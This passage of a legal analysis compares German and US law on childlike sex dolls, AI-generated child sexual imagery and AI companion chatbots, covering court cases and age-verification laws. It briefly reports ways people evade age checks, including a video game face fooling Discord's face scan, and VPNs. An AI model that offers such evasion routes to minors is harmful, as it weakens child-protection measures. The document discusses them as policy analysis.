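A law passes the next stage, necessity, only if no milder measure would have achieved parliament's aims equally well. The two men suggested a general ban on advertising the dolls and a ban on selling them to young people, in response to the complaint that shoppers might come across the dolls by accident on websites such as Amazon.

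The majority replied that these measures would solve a different problem. Section 184l is meant to protect children from adults who see them as sexual objects, not to protect young people from their own sexuality or from an upsetting product page. Under the proposed rules, an adult could still buy and use a doll. The judges also considered a general ban on sales, and a ban on the dolls that carried only a fine, but thought either would be less effective than a criminal ban on making, selling and possessing them.

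This answer is convincing if private use is dangerous. Offenloch did not accept that it was. He thought parliament might have a legitimate interest in protecting people from unwanted encounters with the dolls, but suggested that for this purpose it might have to settle for banning advertising, public display and sales to minors. Whether a milder rule is enough therefore depends on which harm the legislature is allowed to assume.

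### Weighing the ban against the owner's freedom

At the last stage, the judges asked whether the ban was excessive. The majority admitted that it intrudes deeply on private life and punishes people long before they have even prepared an assault. They weighed this against the physical, psychological and sexual integrity of children. They added that the ban prevents only particular kinds of masturbation, and that its penalties are moderate compared with those for other sexual offences.

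The majority also had to consider whether parliament should have accepted a milder rule that was slightly less effective, but they could not see one that would be adequate. They rejected the argument that the men needed their dolls to experience simulated closeness, because nothing suggested that only a childlike doll could provide it. But one of the men had said that he was attracted only to children, and the majority gave no evidence that another kind of doll would help him.

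The men also asked why adult dolls remain legal if childlike dolls are considered practice for abuse, since an adult doll could equally be practice for rape. The judges answered that adults, unlike children, can consent to the sex that a doll imitates.

Finally, the judges rejected the complaint that the offence was too vague. The ban covers only dolls that are clearly childlike to an objective observer who considers the doll as a whole. A doll as short as a child but with a woman's developed body falls outside it, so the "petite adult" doll discussed earlier would be legal in Germany. A talking robot's voice can count as one sign that it is childlike.

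### Reactions to the decision

In *Verbot von Kindersexpuppen*, a commentary for the newspaper taz, Rath (2026) objected that the facts were far from clear. He wrote that because the ban on child sex dolls was aimed at paedophiles, nobody protested publicly when parliament passed it.

In October, *Scham-Reflexe* (Jürgensen, 2026) took up Offenloch's charge that section 184l is "legislation of morality" (English translation from the court's press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints challenging criminal law provisions*, Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2026). Jürgensen thinks moral ideas still limit what constitutional lawyers are willing to protect, through a kind of shame reflex. He sees the same pattern in the regulation of gambling, prostitution and drugs. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because parliament justified the doll ban by the danger to children, while much of the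 harm from gambling and drugs falls on the adults who choose them.

Before the ban passed, *The new criminal liability for the possession of sex dolls imitating children* objected on more practical grounds, arguing that the offence was a means of opening investigations and would make prevention work with paedophiles harder. The two men similarly complained in court that criminalising possession makes a doll's owner a suspect, whose home police can search more easily than other people's.

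The Netherlands has also had an offence covering childlike sex dolls since 2025, although the research its government commissioned was inconclusive. By May 2026 the European Union was revising its directive on child sexual abuse, and the proposed definition of abuse material would cover these dolls.

### Two imagined chatbot bans

Suppose the German parliament created two new offences. The first would punish anyone who offered or used an AI companion with the sexual persona of a child under fourteen. The second would punish anyone who offered or used any romantic chatbot, including one for adults. The table shows how each might fare under the majority's reasoning, though this is analysis, not law.

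| Step | Childlike personas | All romantic chatbots for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the core of private life? | Yes, if parliament may assume a risk to children | Doubtful, because the main risk is to the user |
| Preventing lowered inhibition | Needs new evidence about chatbots | Needs evidence of harm to other people |
| Preventing normalisation | Probably holds | Probably fails |
| Suitable? | Yes | Only if parliament first shows a legitimate aim |
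| Necessary? | Probably for operators, doubtful for users | Probably not |
| Not excessive? | Depends on how the state enforces it | Probably excessive |

The evidence about dolls would not automatically support a ban on AI companions with childlike personas. Beier was worried about physical acts with a lifelike object, and Bussweiler about dolls that police had seized. Parliament would need at least a comparable warning from clinicians or investigators who had dealt with chatbots. That would probably satisfy the majority, but Offenloch would want findings linking the chatbots to abuse. Parliament might also find it harder to excuse a lack of research, since operators keep records that researchers could study, within the limits described earlier.

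The argument about normalisation applies more easily to AI companions, because the judges took it from a decision about fictional depictions, which also have no body. It is strongest when a company offers a childlike persona to the public. It is weaker when one person creates a persona at home, because that persona has no audience. Offenloch had already objected that private doll use can't change what society accepts.

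German authorities can already restrict such services in some ways. In December 2025, the review board of BzKJ, Germany's media protection agency for young people, added a web page offering unlimited free AI images to the non-public part of its list of media harmful to minors (BzKJ, 2026). It did so because of sexual material depicting children and adolescents. The decision concerned generated images, so it gives little guidance on an AI persona that only produces text.

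Punishing users would be harder to defend than punishing operators. The majority in the doll case denied that the ban punishes thoughts, because buying or possessing a doll is conduct that others can perceive. Typing a fantasy into a program on one's own computer is closer to writing a diary. A ban on written exchanges would also raise questions about freedom of expression that the doll case did not.

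The judges may also answer the necessity question differently for AI companions. A ban on selling dolls leaves existing dolls in people's homes, but a company that runs a companion on its own servers can block a persona and end its use immediately. Requiring the company to do so might therefore work as well as punishing the user. That requirement would not reach people who run a model at home. Finding them could require searches of private computers, which would count against the ban at the final stage.

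A ban on all romantic chatbots for adults would be hard to justify, because German criminal law has to protect other people or the public. The best-supported worries about AI companions for adults are dependence and withdrawal, which mostly affect the user. Without a risk to someone else, the majority's reason for excluding private use from the core of private life no longer applies.

Some romantic conversations with a chatbot might fall outside the untouchable core. The core protects the freedom to keep one's sexuality to oneself, and people who use a commercial chatbot share their messages with a company. The majority also left open whether every part of a relationship-like life with a doll belongs to sexuality. Conversations outside the core would still have strong protection as part of private life.

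Parliament could justify a ban on romantic chatbots as a way to stop men from seeing women as objects. It would then need evidence that people who use these chatbots treat others worse, which the surveys of doll owners can't provide. The judges' defence of adult dolls would also count against a ban, because a chatbot that imitates lawful sex and romance between consenting adults does not make a crime seem normal.

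Parliament would also have less freedom to act on a suspicion of harm. The majority gave it that freedom because hardly anyone could study childlike dolls properly, but researchers have already run short randomised trials of adult AI companions. A legislature that wanted a complete ban could reasonably be expected to wait for longer studies or commission them.

Milder rules would also be easier to recommend for AI companions than for childlike dolls. A ban on selling the dolls to minors did not address the danger that parliament saw in adults' use of them. A rule against companion features that increase dependence would address the harm directly and leave adults free to use the product. A complete ban on companions would also undermine part of the doll decision. The majority told the two men that simulated closeness need not come from a childlike doll, and an adult AI companion is one of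 the few other places where they might look for it.

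## Does American law treat dolls and chatbots as products or as speech?

German judges let parliament ban childlike dolls without proof that the dolls endanger children. Whether an American legislature has the same freedom depends largely on whether it is banning a product or speech. A ban on a product usually needs only a plausible reason. The First Amendment protects speech, so a ban on speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the ban serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Some age limits on sexual websites have faced a more lenient test since *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

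So when the evidence of harm is uncertain, the state tends to win a case about a product and lose one about speech. Kentucky's Attorney General defended the state's doll ban by quoting a ruling that ordinary laws "need not be supported by scientific studies or empirical data". But when the Supreme Court considered computer-generated sexual images of children in 2002, it demanded a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse than the government had shown, and nobody has shown such a connection for dolls either.

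### Kentucky's case against Kenneth Moore

Since July 2024, knowingly possessing a childlike sex doll has been a Class D felony in Kentucky, according to the Kentucky Legislature's *Possession of a child sex doll* (2024). Class D felonies carry one to five years in prison. A year later, police arrested Kenneth Moore, a 50-year-old from Sturgis. WEKU's *AG Coleman files legal briefing supporting state ban* (2026) reports that he was accused of having three such dolls and dozens of videos and images of child sexual abuse.

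Only one of the grand jury's sixteen counts concerned dolls, and it alleged trafficking. Kentucky law presumes that anyone with more than one childlike doll intends to traffic in them, although the defendant can rebut this. Its definition of trafficking also includes manufacturing, so someone who makes a doll at home for himself is in a much worse position than in England.

Moore asked the court in February 2026 to strike down the law. His petition described the doll as "essentially papier-mached out of different materials", with another doll's head attached (Ladd, 2026, *KY man challenges constitutionality of child sex doll ban. AG pushes back*). He argued that the police had mistaken a doll of a petite woman for one of a child, and that the law did not explain how to tell the two apart. He also said the law's definition could cover a Barbie or a realistic baby doll.

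The attorney general answered that ordinary toys are neither anatomically correct nor intended for sexual acts. He added that a defendant whose own conduct is clearly illegal can't complain that the law might be unclear for somebody else, and he offered to let the judge inspect the dolls. This answers the argument about Barbies well. The argument about a petite woman is harder to dismiss because it concerns Moore's own doll, but what that doll looks like may be more a question for a jury than a reason to strike down the law.

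Moore's privacy argument relied on a 1992 Kentucky decision, *Commonwealth v. Wasson*, which protects private immorality that doesn't harm others. He said there was no evidence that owning a doll harmed anyone. The attorney general replied that dolls let potential abusers practise, that abusers can show them to children, and that dolls make abuse seem normal. The attorney general also called it unrealistic to think that a doll would satisfy an owner's desire for a real child.

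This states the escalation claim far more confidently than the research supports. An official from the attorney general's office had likewise testified at a legislative hearing in January 2024 that people who use the dolls go on to abuse children, if they have not already. But if the law needs only a rational basis, the state doesn't have to prove the claim, and the legislature didn't have to make findings.

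Moore also objected to the presumption about trafficking because it might relieve prosecutors of proving his intent. The attorney general said that judges use such a presumption only to decide whether a case goes to the jury and should leave it out of the jury's instructions.

### Is a doll a device or a depiction?

Moore called a childlike sex doll "both an act of expression and a masturbatory tool". The attorney general treated "masturbatory tool" as an admission and argued that a sexual device does not become speech just because its owner wants to express something, any more than a drug pipe becomes speech because it has artwork on it.

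The attorney general relied mainly on *Sewell v. Georgia* (1978). Sewell had been convicted under Georgia's obscenity law after selling a pornographic magazine and a device described as an artificial vagina. He also argued that police had violated the First Amendment by seizing other devices from his shop. The Supreme Court dismissed his appeal "for want of a substantial federal question". Such a dismissal counts as a decision on the merits, so the attorney general inferred that the First Amendment doesn't protect sexual devices.

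*Sewell* is weak support for such a broad conclusion. The Court gave no reasons, the conviction may have rested on the magazine, and a dismissal of this kind binds other courts only on points the Court had to decide. The conclusion is still plausible, since neither the Fifth Circuit nor the Eleventh treated sex toys as speech in the Texas and Alabama cases discussed earlier.

A better argument for Moore would have been that a childlike doll differs from a vibrator because of what it represents. Kentucky allows an otherwise identical doll that looks like an adult. The attorney general himself wrote that the appeal of a childlike doll is that it looks like a minor. His claim that dolls make abuse seem normal, a common reason for restricting pictures, also depends on what people understand when they look at a doll.

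However, Kentucky bans only dolls intended for sexual acts. A sculptor could display an identical figure in a gallery without breaking the law, so the ban depends on intended use as well as appearance. It is therefore reasonable to call the doll a device, though less obviously so than the attorney general suggested.

Some prosecutors have instead wanted dolls to count as depictions. Norway could punish doll owners only because its Supreme Court held that a doll is one. American prosecutors tried the same approach in Kenton County, Kentucky, in a case that seems to predate the state's doll ban. A judge dismissed the charge because a doll is not a person and therefore not child pornography, according to WCPO's *Is buying a 'child sex doll' from China a crime?*. Kentucky's legislators created a separate offence for dolls, which made a First Amendment defence harder because the state no longer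 had to call them pornography.

In October 2026 a Union County judge upheld the law against Moore's challenge, as Ladd (2026) reported in *Court upholds Kentucky's ban on child sex dolls after constitutional challenge*. The judge may not have agreed with the attorney general about *Sewell* or with his claims about abuse, since Moore could have lost simply by failing to overcome the strong presumption that Kentucky's laws are constitutional. The ruling is also a trial court decision, so it does not bind judges in other states.

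### Four Supreme Court decisions on private possession

If a court treated a childlike doll as a depiction, Kentucky would have much more trouble punishing people for keeping one at home. Two months before the Kentucky ruling, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided a similar question about AI-generated images. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion, which discusses four Supreme Court decisions.

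In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's home. Obscenity has no First Amendment protection in public. Under the test the Court later set in *Miller v. California*, a work is obscene if it meets three conditions:

- an average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex;
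- it shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct;
- the work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Georgia could have punished someone for selling the films, but the Court held that it could not punish a man merely for having them at home. The Court also rejected the state's argument that it could do so to protect his mind from their effects. His right to have them came from the privacy of the home and his freedom of thought, whether or not the films had any value.

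*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned the sale of two films of boys to an undercover police officer. The Court allowed states to ban sexual material made with real children even when it is not obscene. Making such a film abuses a child, the film is a permanent record of the abuse, and its circulation adds to the harm. Sales also give people a financial reason to make more.

Eight years later, *Osborne v. Ohio* extended that reasoning to the home. Police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in Osborne's house, and he argued that *Stanley* protected him. The Court disagreed because Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children, not to control his thoughts, and punishing buyers could reduce demand.

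Congress then went further in 1996 by banning computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck this down. Nobody had abused a child to make the images, so the reasons for *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not apply, and the law covered images that were not obscene. The government offered four other justifications, all of which failed:

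1. Abusers could use the images to seduce children. The Court said the government can't ban material fit for adults because it might reach children.
2. The images could encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. The Court said that a "mere tendency" to encourage crime is not enough reason to ban speech.
3. A ban would help to shrink the market for images of real abuse. The Court thought the reverse more likely, since few producers would risk prison by abusing a child if computer images sold just as well.
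4. Prosecutors could not easily tell real images from virtual ones. The Court said that the government can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

The second justification is the escalation claim, on which the American court was much stricter than Germany's judges.

### AI-generated images in *United States v. Anderegg*

Congress tried again in 2003 with a narrower law that covers obscene visual depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the minor exists. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin.

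The government says he installed Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, on his own laptop. It alleges that he added components so the program could depict genitals, then generated hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. The government conceded that none of the charged images showed an actual child. It charged him with producing obscene images, distributing them, transferring them to someone under sixteen, and possessing them.

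The Seventh Circuit considered only the possession charge, and held on 25 August 2026 that *Stanley* protected him against it. The government had argued that his case was different because the laptop and software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that Stanley's films almost certainly had too. They also refused to limit *Stanley* to obscene material about adults, because the decision had depended on where the material was, not what it showed.

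The government then repeated the arguments that had failed in 2002. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying a decision that predates modern image generators, but as a lower court they had to follow it. The Supreme Court had left room for better evidence of a connection to abuse, but the government supplied none. The judges' own reading of the research was inconclusive. They cited a federal report in which 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child sexual abuse material had engaged in aggravating conduct, either earlier or at the same time. According to an older report, most research did not suggest that viewing the material, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sexual offences.

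The panel was unanimous, according to *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, by the child-protection group PACT. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge agreed in a separate opinion that precedent required the result but said the courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance.

After *Anderegg*, the rules in the Seventh Circuit look like this.

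| Sexual material | Keeping it at home | Selling or sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene, showing adults | Protected under *Stanley* | Not protected |
| Showing a real child, obscene or not | Not protected under *Osborne* | Not protected under *Ferber* |
| Showing a virtual child, not obscene | Protected under *Free Speech Coalition* | Protected under *Free Speech Coalition* |
| Showing a virtual child, obscene | Protected under *Anderegg* | Not protected |

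The protection for virtual images is limited. Anderegg still faces the charges of producing, distributing and transferring them. Someone who keeps AI-generated images at home has often made them himself, so prosecutors may be able to charge him with making them instead of possessing them. In June 2026 a jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man who had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as abused minors, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026). Receiving obscene images of children can also be a crime, even if the children are fictional. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a First Amendment defence from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime.

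*Free Speech Coalition* also did not rule on "morphed" images, which are pictures of real children altered to make them sexual. Moore faces five counts over videos of this kind, which according to the attorney general show the face of someone he knows. Most federal appeals courts that have considered such images have held that the First Amendment does not protect them, because they can harm the child whose face appears. In an Ohio case, a lawyer put children's faces from stock photographs onto adults' bodies to show how hard fakes are to recognise. The Sixth Circuit held in 2012 that the First Amendment did not protect even these images. The same rule would probably apply to an AI companion that used a real child's photograph in sexual images.

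### Why an image can be safer to own than a doll

Someone in Wisconsin can now keep a photorealistic obscene image of a virtual child at home, while someone in Kentucky can go to prison for a childlike doll made of papier-mâché. In explaining this difference, the Kentucky attorney general accepted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar claims about harm in 2002, but said it did so only because that case was about speech. The Constitution protects most speech even when it may lead to harm, while privacy rights cover only conduct that does not harm others.

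That explanation is coherent, but it has little to do with which object is more dangerous. There is hardly any evidence that a doll poses a greater risk than a realistic image, and an image is much easier to copy and send to a child.

It may also be hard to distinguish a doll from an image. The federal law in *Anderegg* covers visual depictions, including sculptures. If a prosecutor in Wisconsin used it against the owner of a childlike doll by calling the doll an obscene sculpture, the owner could invoke *Stanley* with a good chance of success. If the state had its own doll ban, the prosecutor could call the same object a device and avoid that defense.

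The attorney general argued that Kentucky's ban would survive even strict scrutiny because preventing child abuse is a compelling interest and the law bans only one type of device. The interest is compelling, but the state would also have to show that banning dolls helps prevent abuse, and the brief's arguments closely resemble those that failed in *Free Speech Coalition*.

### Character.AI as a product

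The leading early ruling on whether an AI companion's words are speech came from a lawsuit over a child's death. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, blamed a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* and sued the developer, Character Technologies. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

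Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the company compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games. The comparison was sensible because the Supreme Court has treated video games as protected speech since 2011. But people write most of a game character's lines, while Character.AI produces new sentences in response to each user.

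On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) summarised this as a ruling that the output is not protected speech, which goes too far because Conway left the question open. She was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, before either side had presented evidence.

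She also allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output. That right could matter more than whether the output counts as speech. *Stanley* protects a person who reads or watches something, and the judges in *Anderegg* applied it to images generated by Stable Diffusion without treating their machine origin as a reason for less protection. A user might therefore be able to challenge a ban on an AI companion even if its output isn't anyone's speech.

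Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. American courts have long made a similar distinction for books. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, reasoning that a printed book is a product but the information in it is not. A failure to check users' ages looks like a defect in an app. A chatbot's repeated declarations of love are harder to classify as a defect or an idea, because the app's design produces the words.

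Free-speech groups criticised the ruling. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) called Conway's treatment of the First Amendment "cursory". FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) described AI as an "integral and pervasive tool" for communicating and finding information. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argued that Conway had got the question wrong.

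The critics are right that chatbots' words can inform and persuade people no matter who or what wrote them. If chatbot output had no protection, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticise the government and defend the law as product regulation. But if everything a chatbot writes had full protection, a company could describe almost any dangerous feature as a message, even though none of its employees chose the words or knew that a particular user would see them. Conway's distinction between defects and ideas avoids both problems if courts can apply it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her ruling.

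### Minnesota's ban on nudification

A more recent case concerns a Minnesota law that restricts an AI tool directly by banning technology that generates fake nude images of real people. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July 2026. On 31 July, the day before the law took effect, a federal judge refused to block it temporarily (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). On 4 September, the court also refused to suspend it for the rest of the lawsuit (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

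These decisions leave the law in force but do not settle whether it is constitutional. In Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, Mike Masnick condemned nudification apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad". Even if Minnesota wins, the result may not help a state that wants to ban fictional personas. A fake nude, like a morphed image, injures an identifiable person, whereas an invented character has no reputation or privacy to lose.

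### One childlike persona in three forms

Suppose a company sells a silent childlike sex doll in Kentucky. It later adds a speaker and a chatbot whose persona says she is twelve. Finally, it drops the body and offers the persona as an app that exchanges sexual messages in text.

The silent doll is the easiest for the state to ban. Kentucky regards it as a device, and the October ruling lets the state keep prosecuting people under its law. The buyer can't rely on *Stanley* unless he persuades a court that the doll is a depiction. He could point to its childlike face and body, but the state would answer that he bought it for sex rather than to look at.

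Adding the chatbot would not legalise the doll, and Kentucky's definition includes robots. Prosecutors could also use the persona's stated age as evidence that the doll represents a minor, since the First Amendment generally allows them to use speech to prove a crime.

A doll with an adult body and a childlike persona would be a harder case. Kentucky's definition requires "features" of a minor, which might include a voice. But if the state applied the law this way, it would be punishing the owner of an otherwise legal doll mainly for what the doll says, and he would have a much stronger free-speech argument.

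The text-only app falls outside Kentucky's doll ban, and the federal law in *Anderegg* covers only visual depictions. A state could still prosecute the company for obscenity if the messages met the *Miller* test, because words alone can be obscene. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), which the Seventh Circuit cites, another appeals court upheld a man's convictions for text-only emails as well as for cartoons. If the app added generated pictures of the persona, the law in *Anderegg* could also apply.

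The user's legal protection might depend on where the software runs. Someone who ran the persona on his own computer and kept the conversations there would resemble Anderegg, and *Stanley* would probably protect him. Someone who used the company's app would receive each message over the internet from a company that might keep a copy. Courts have repeatedly refused to extend *Stanley* to receiving or transporting obscene material, even for private use. Running the persona on one's own computer is thus better protected, and it is also harder for the state to regulate because no company operates the software.

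A parent whose child had used the app could bring a case like Garcia's. Her lawyers would do best to focus on how the company built the app, for example whether it checked ages or let the persona start sexual conversations with anyone. The company would reply that the persona's words caused the harm and that those words were speech. Even if a court rejected that reply, a law that punished the user for his conversations with the chatbot would still have to overcome the First Amendment's protection for the words he wrote himself.

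## How can access be limited by age?

Doll laws make little use of age limits. The bans on childlike dolls apply to adults as well as minors, and Germany's constitutional judges thought a ban on sales to minors would solve a different problem. For dolls that look like adults, legislators mostly rely on general rules about adult shops and sexual material. A failed Texas bill was unusual in that it would have required online sellers of sex toys to check buyers' ages.

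Legislators have had little reason to do more, because a child would find it hard to get a doll. The company that planned Houston's robot brothel was going to charge at least $2,000 for a doll. A fourteen-year-old would also need a way to pay, someone to take delivery, and a place to hide an object the size of a person. An AI companion may be free, and it runs on a phone the child already owns. Its operator therefore has to check users' ages, whereas price and delivery keep most children away from dolls without any check.

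### Four ways to check a user's age

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box. It collects very little information, but a child can lie. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had signed up as adults.

A company can ask for an identity document instead, usually with a selfie to show that it belongs to the user. This gives an exact age, though a child may get past a careless check with a parent's licence, and some adults have no suitable document. Collecting documents also gives hackers something to steal. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers who attacked one of its contractors might have obtained ID photos that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age.

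Software can also estimate age from a picture of the user's face. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs. On visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in a test a decade earlier. That is accurate enough to recognise a forty-year-old as an adult, but not to tell a seventeen-year-old from an eighteen-year-old. A company can reduce the risk of admitting minors by accepting only people who look at least 25, but then many younger adults have to prove their age in another way. Some programs are also easy to trick. In July 2025, British users got past Discord's face check with the face of a video game character.

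The fourth method is to infer age from behaviour. OpenAI began doing this across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, using signals such as how old an account is, when its owner is active and what age they gave. Adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. Most users don't have to show documents, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour, and it knows little about new users. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults.

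Suppose an AI companion has a million users, of whom 50,000 are minors. A system that misses 12% of the minors would treat 6,000 of them as adults. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, 47,500 adults would have to prove their age, which is more than the 44,000 minors it caught. The company could raise the threshold for flagging users so that fewer adults are flagged, but the system would then miss more minors.

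Minors can get around even an accurate age check. The check may establish who opened an account, but an older brother can lend his phone. Users can also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Proton VPN reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% when the country's age checks for pornography began in July 2025. A teenager who runs a published model on a home computer won't face an age check.

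### What the Supreme Court decided in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

American states can require age checks for some sexual material. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes the Court's decision to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that their visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's material is "sexual material harmful to minors". That term roughly means material that is obscene for minors but may be lawful for adults.

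A trade group for the adult industry challenged the law. The trial judge, David Ezra, ruled against Texas partly because there were "more effective and less restrictive" ways of protecting children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. A 2004 Supreme Court decision supported his ruling. It found a similar federal law probably unconstitutional under strict scrutiny, because filtering software might protect children while restricting adults less.

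On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law under intermediate scrutiny, a test between strict scrutiny and the rational-basis test. A law passes if it serves an important interest and isn't substantially broader than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so Texas could check ages to keep them out. The check burdened adults only incidentally, since they could see the material after proving their age. Filtering software might work equally well or better, but under this test Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive method. Thomas also pointed out that shops commonly check ages before selling sexual material in person.

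Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by two colleagues. She thought the Texas law might well have passed strict scrutiny, but objected to the Court applying a lower standard. She argued that the law regulated speech directly, because whether it applied to a website depended on how much sexual material the site carried. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* similarly criticises the Court for creating a category of "partially protected speech".

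An age check before erotic role-play would fit the decision fairly well, at least when the role-play would be obscene for minors. Texas's threshold would not suit a chatbot, though, because it depends on what share of a website's pages is pornographic, and a companion has no fixed set of pages to measure.

It is less clear that states can require age checks for anything else. The Congressional Research Service notes that obscenity is the only kind of speech for which the Court has so far let legislators set different content limits for adults and minors. In 2011 the Court applied strict scrutiny to a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. A chatbot that remembers a teenager's birthday and says it missed her isn't obscene. To defend an age limit on that kind of companionship, a state would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny or persuade judges that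 it is regulating a product's design, a question *Garcia* left unsettled.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 1119, the operator of a companion must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong contrast this with many other state laws, which protect minors only once an operator knows, or should know, that a user is under 18. Those laws give operators some reason not to find out users' ages.

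For apps, the age signal from the operating system or app store places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. In a web browser, the operator must instead have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor. The attorney general's draft regulations would reject self-declaration but accept facial estimates, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

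This makes the browser rule stricter than the app rule. As passed in 2025, the statute behind the app signal requires the account holder to enter an age but not to prove it. The signal is therefore also self-declared, though it is more reliable when a parent sets up the phone. A child who sets it up alone can claim to be an adult once, and every app will then treat the child as one.

Treating every user as a child might be acceptable to a company that makes a homework assistant, but not to one that sells artificial girlfriends. The operator would have to take reasonable measures to stop the companion from expressing romantic interest in anyone, including adults. Its memory would be off by default and sessions would be limited to an hour. Adults could change those settings only once the operator knew they were adults.

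Operators can also exclude children. They then only have to check ages and publish a description of how they do it, without the risk assessments and audits. The law therefore gives companies a financial reason to turn teenagers away rather than build a safer version for them.

New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature unless the operator has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. An operator that hasn't checked therefore can't offer the features to anyone, even though the law's definition of a "covered minor", someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, seems to make ignorance a defence. The law firm Fox Rothschild reads the statute the same way and says it shifts the burden towards checking everybody.

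Until the state's regulations are in force, a check must meet several conditions:

- It must reasonably guard against circumvention.
- The operator can believe users who say they are minors, but not users who say they are adults.
- The operator must offer more than one method. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.
- The operator must delete the information immediately after the attempt to determine age, unless another law requires keeping it, and can't use it for anything else.

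The identification condition protects anonymity less than it seems to. A face scan requires no document, so it meets the condition even if the operator sees the user's face.

An operator in New York can avoid age checks by removing the unsafe features for everyone, a choice similar to California's. But New York's list of unsafe features includes flattery and "personal opinions", and the law covers almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so general-purpose chatbots will probably need age checks too. New York also has no exception for parental consent, whereas California lets parents change the default settings. The Business Council, a New York business group, objected in its memo *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential technology.

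### Australia's codes and the GUARD Act

Australia restricts access to particular material instead of companionship itself. Industry groups drafted codes under its online safety law, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, registered the ones that cover chatbots in September 2025. They took effect in March 2026. Companies must use age assurance, which can't be self-declaration alone, before giving people access to companions that can produce sexually explicit material or certain other content, such as encouragement of self-harm. The codes still allow a fifteen-year-old to have an affectionate chatbot that can't produce that material. An American version limited to sexual content would be easier to defend under *Paxton* than New York's list.

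Senator Josh Hawley's federal GUARD Act would go furthest. It would ban AI companions for minors, and a substitute text he put forward, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), would require age verification for chatbots. As introduced in October 2025, the bill would have made companies freeze existing accounts until users supplied verifiable proof of age. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

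The GUARD Act was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate in late June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), and no vote is known to have followed by early December. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues that the bill would restrict speech, cut parents out of the decision and deprive minors of companions that act as tutors or coaches. The last objection depends on how broadly courts would read "companion", since Hawley denies that the bill bans children from chatbots in general.

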